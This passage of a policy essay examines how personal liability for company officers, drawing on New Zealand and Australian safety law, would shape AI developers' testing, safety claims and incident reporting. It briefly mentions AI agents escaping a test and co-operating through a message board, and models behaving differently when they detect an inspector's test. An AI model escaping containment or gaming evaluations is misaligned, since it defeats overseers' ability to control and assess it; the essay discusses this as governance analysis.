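### Why New Zealand narrowed its officers' duty

New Zealand's government decided that its law made directors worry about the wrong things. In a Cabinet paper published by the business ministry, MBIE, the minister proposed separating officers' duties from management's responsibilities so that officers could concentrate on governance. The paper recommended stating explicitly that an officer's duty excludes liability for management actions, and sorting the six due diligence steps into three broader groups.

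The reasons for the bill were mostly clarity and cost. *Legislation will increase workplace harm, select committee told* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Brooke van Velden, the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee in March 2026 that the existing rules were confusing and too expensive. It also reports that the committee heard her bill would increase harm. The ministry had begun a large consultation in June 2024. Although a consultation can establish that directors are confused, it can't show that their confusion made anyone less safe.

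The bill received royal assent on 9 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 April 2027, according to *New Zealand enacts significant health and safety reforms* (Creagh, 2026). Creagh warned that the changes were politically contentious and that politicians could revisit them after the next election.

Simpson Grierson's *Health and safety reform becomes law* explains that the Act separates an officer's safety duties in governing the company from those of any operational job she also does there. The conviction of Tony Gibson was part of the background. A chief executive does both kinds of work, so in a similar case the lawyers would probably argue about which kind supervising the night shift was. Gibson's successors might respond by recording which role they were in for each decision, which would add paperwork. They might also take less interest in the wharf, although the Pike River inquiry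 wanted the people who govern companies to take more.

Two other changes may do more to reduce paperwork. Companies with fewer than 20 workers will have to deal mainly with "critical risks", such as those that could kill or seriously injure someone. And a company that follows an approved code of practice for a particular risk will count as having met its duty for that risk, according to MBIE's *Health and safety reform*. A company that knows what it must do to comply has less reason to commission a consultant's opinion.

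An approved code can go out of date or require too little, and the reform lets outside groups draft codes and submit them to the regulator. These weaknesses would matter more for AI than they do for forklifts. A code written in January 2026 for testing AI agents would probably have included little about hundreds of agents co-operating through an improvised message board.

### Paper that did not protect anyone

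Defensive paperwork gives executives little protection when courts examine what the company actually did. Aricell's chief executive went to prison even though the company had a written procedure for assessing risks. A New South Wales roofing firm's director was at fault partly because he had not checked that the firm was using its own safety systems. Gunningham describes an older case in the same state in which a court convicted a chief executive who did not know in detail how workers cleaned out containers and had relied on others to enforce the procedures.

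These cases should make a well-advised executive want to know what happens on site, but she may just ask for more reports. The sixth step of the Australian duty is meant to prevent this by requiring officers to check that safety resources and procedures exist in practice.

Records also have uses that their writers did not intend. Someone who writes a memo to protect herself may name the person who ignored her. The warning to the Auckland port's board about unreliable accident figures became some of the best evidence against Gibson, and TSB's records showed regulators what Carlos Abarca had relied on. A company that kept no records would be harder to prosecute and would learn less from its accidents. So the aim should be to produce fewer documents that nobody reads and to improve those that an inspector or engineer would need.

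### Testing the control, not the file

An inspector can avoid rewarding paperwork by asking to see a safeguard work. At Dana's company, the inspector might run a known example of bad behaviour through the monitoring system to see whether it raises an alarm, or ask the duty manager, without warning, to shut down a test. A consultant's report would not help Dana pass, so in the earlier calculation it would no longer reduce her chance of conviction, and she would spend the money on the repair.

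*Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk published by Queensland's safety regulator, is based on this thinking. It urges managers to doubt their own safety activities and find out what those activities actually do. Such checks have limits, because an alarm that works during an inspection may be ignored on a Sunday night, and AI models might behave differently if they can detect that an inspector is testing them.

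Gunningham would also change whom the authorities prosecute. Whether or not anyone was hurt, he wants prosecutors to weigh defendants' records, how far they fell short and how serious the risk was. Ordinary negligence would not be enough. He would mostly target senior executives and directors, who control the money, rather than site managers. Under his test, the companies in the Gretley case would still have been culpable, but the mine managers would not.

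He is equally critical of regulators who never prosecute, because then nothing deters a company that has decided to ignore them. Gunningham and Sinclair found a few inspectors who kept the trust of people at their mines by giving advice first and using their powers only when managers refused to act. One mine manager described his inspector as wanting to "coach and counsel" unless a company was stubborn.

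But prosecuting people over risks that hurt nobody could discourage companies from reporting near misses, and regulators often learn about near misses from those reports. Someone in the mining study complained that investigators had begun looking into incidents without a serious outcome, and worried that people would stop reporting them. The law that worked best in Dana's calculation, which punishes a skipped test before any accident, would have the same problem if it relied on her to report herself.

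Protected reporting can reduce the problem. An executive who reports an incident would know that prosecutors couldn't use the report itself against her, though they could still use evidence they found elsewhere. The protection would not cover false or late reports. According to Price, in *ACARP*, Gunningham and Sinclair's related report for the coal industry suggested a similar but less formal arrangement, in which managers and inspectors would hold regular meetings where anyone could raise a problem without fear of incriminating themselves.

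One objection to barring prosecutors from using an executive's report against her is that a guilty executive could report early to protect herself. That risk may be smaller at an AI developer than in a mine. After a roof collapse, much of the evidence is in the memories of the people who were underground, so it matters a great deal whether they talk. When AI agents escape from a test, logs usually record most of what they did. Prosecutors could give up the executive's report and still have the logs, provided that the law required her to keep them and the agents couldn't alter them.

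### Would Dana sign an honest safety claim?

Several proposals would have an officer vouch for an AI company's safety work. No study seems to have tested how this affects the claims AI developers make, and few of their officers have yet had to sign anything comparable. If an officer had to sign a statement about whether her company's new model could help someone make a biological weapon, her lawyer's likely advice would depend on what the law punished.

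| What the law punishes | What Dana would probably sign |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "The model is safe." |
| A statement that she knows to be false | "We found no evidence that the model is dangerous." |
| A statement made without reasonable grounds | "Ten biologists tried for two weeks and the model helped with two of the five hardest steps. We did not test it with laboratory software." |

The second statement is more cautious than the first, but not much more useful, because it would also be true of a company that had run no tests. The rule gives Dana a reason to avoid a test that might go badly, since she can't knowingly lie about a result she doesn't have. Such a law would need to specify which tests the company must run.

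A regulator can check the third statement, and another laboratory could repeat the test. The statement is more honest because Dana needs grounds for what she says, and writing them down is the easiest way to show she has them. The danger is that her lawyers would list the missing laboratory software among forty pages of other things the company had not tested, where a regulator could easily miss it. Regulators could limit this by asking a few fixed questions, such as what result would have stopped the release and whether any staff disagreed with the conclusion.

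Staff might also become more careful about what they write to each other. If an engineer's message saying "this looks bad" could help convict Dana, someone may suggest he phone her next time. The mining companies' training on self-incrimination makes this plausible. It would be a loss, because individual engineers' doubts are among the facts Dana most needs.

### Would OpenAI still have published its account?

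OpenAI's account of the July 2026 breach included the dates of the earlier warnings its staff had seen. A prosecutor trying to show that an executive had reason to investigate would start with those dates. If executives had faced prison for neglect, their lawyers would probably have advised them to leave the dates out, or to publish nothing until any investigation was over.

Some of the story would have come out anyway. Hugging Face had already announced a break-in, and it would have found it hard to stay silent once it learned who was responsible. But other developers needed the details, such as how the agents had got out and which warnings staff had missed. In New South Wales such details could take two years to emerge. If an AI company had to wait that long to learn how its rivals' tests had failed, it would already be testing much more powerful agents.

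But companies keep quiet even without the threat of prison. OpenAI had published only a minority of the incidents that, according to California's complaint, it acknowledged to investigators with legal powers. It had other reasons to say little, including its reputation and the risk of being sued. Personal liability would probably reduce what developers publish voluntarily, but what they published was already incomplete.

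A law could therefore require the report. California's SB 53 already does, but it penalizes only the company. If a law gave a named executive three days to report an escape, protected her if she met the deadline, and penalized her personally if she knowingly missed it, silence would be riskier for her than reporting. Her lawyer would then have a reason to advise her to report.
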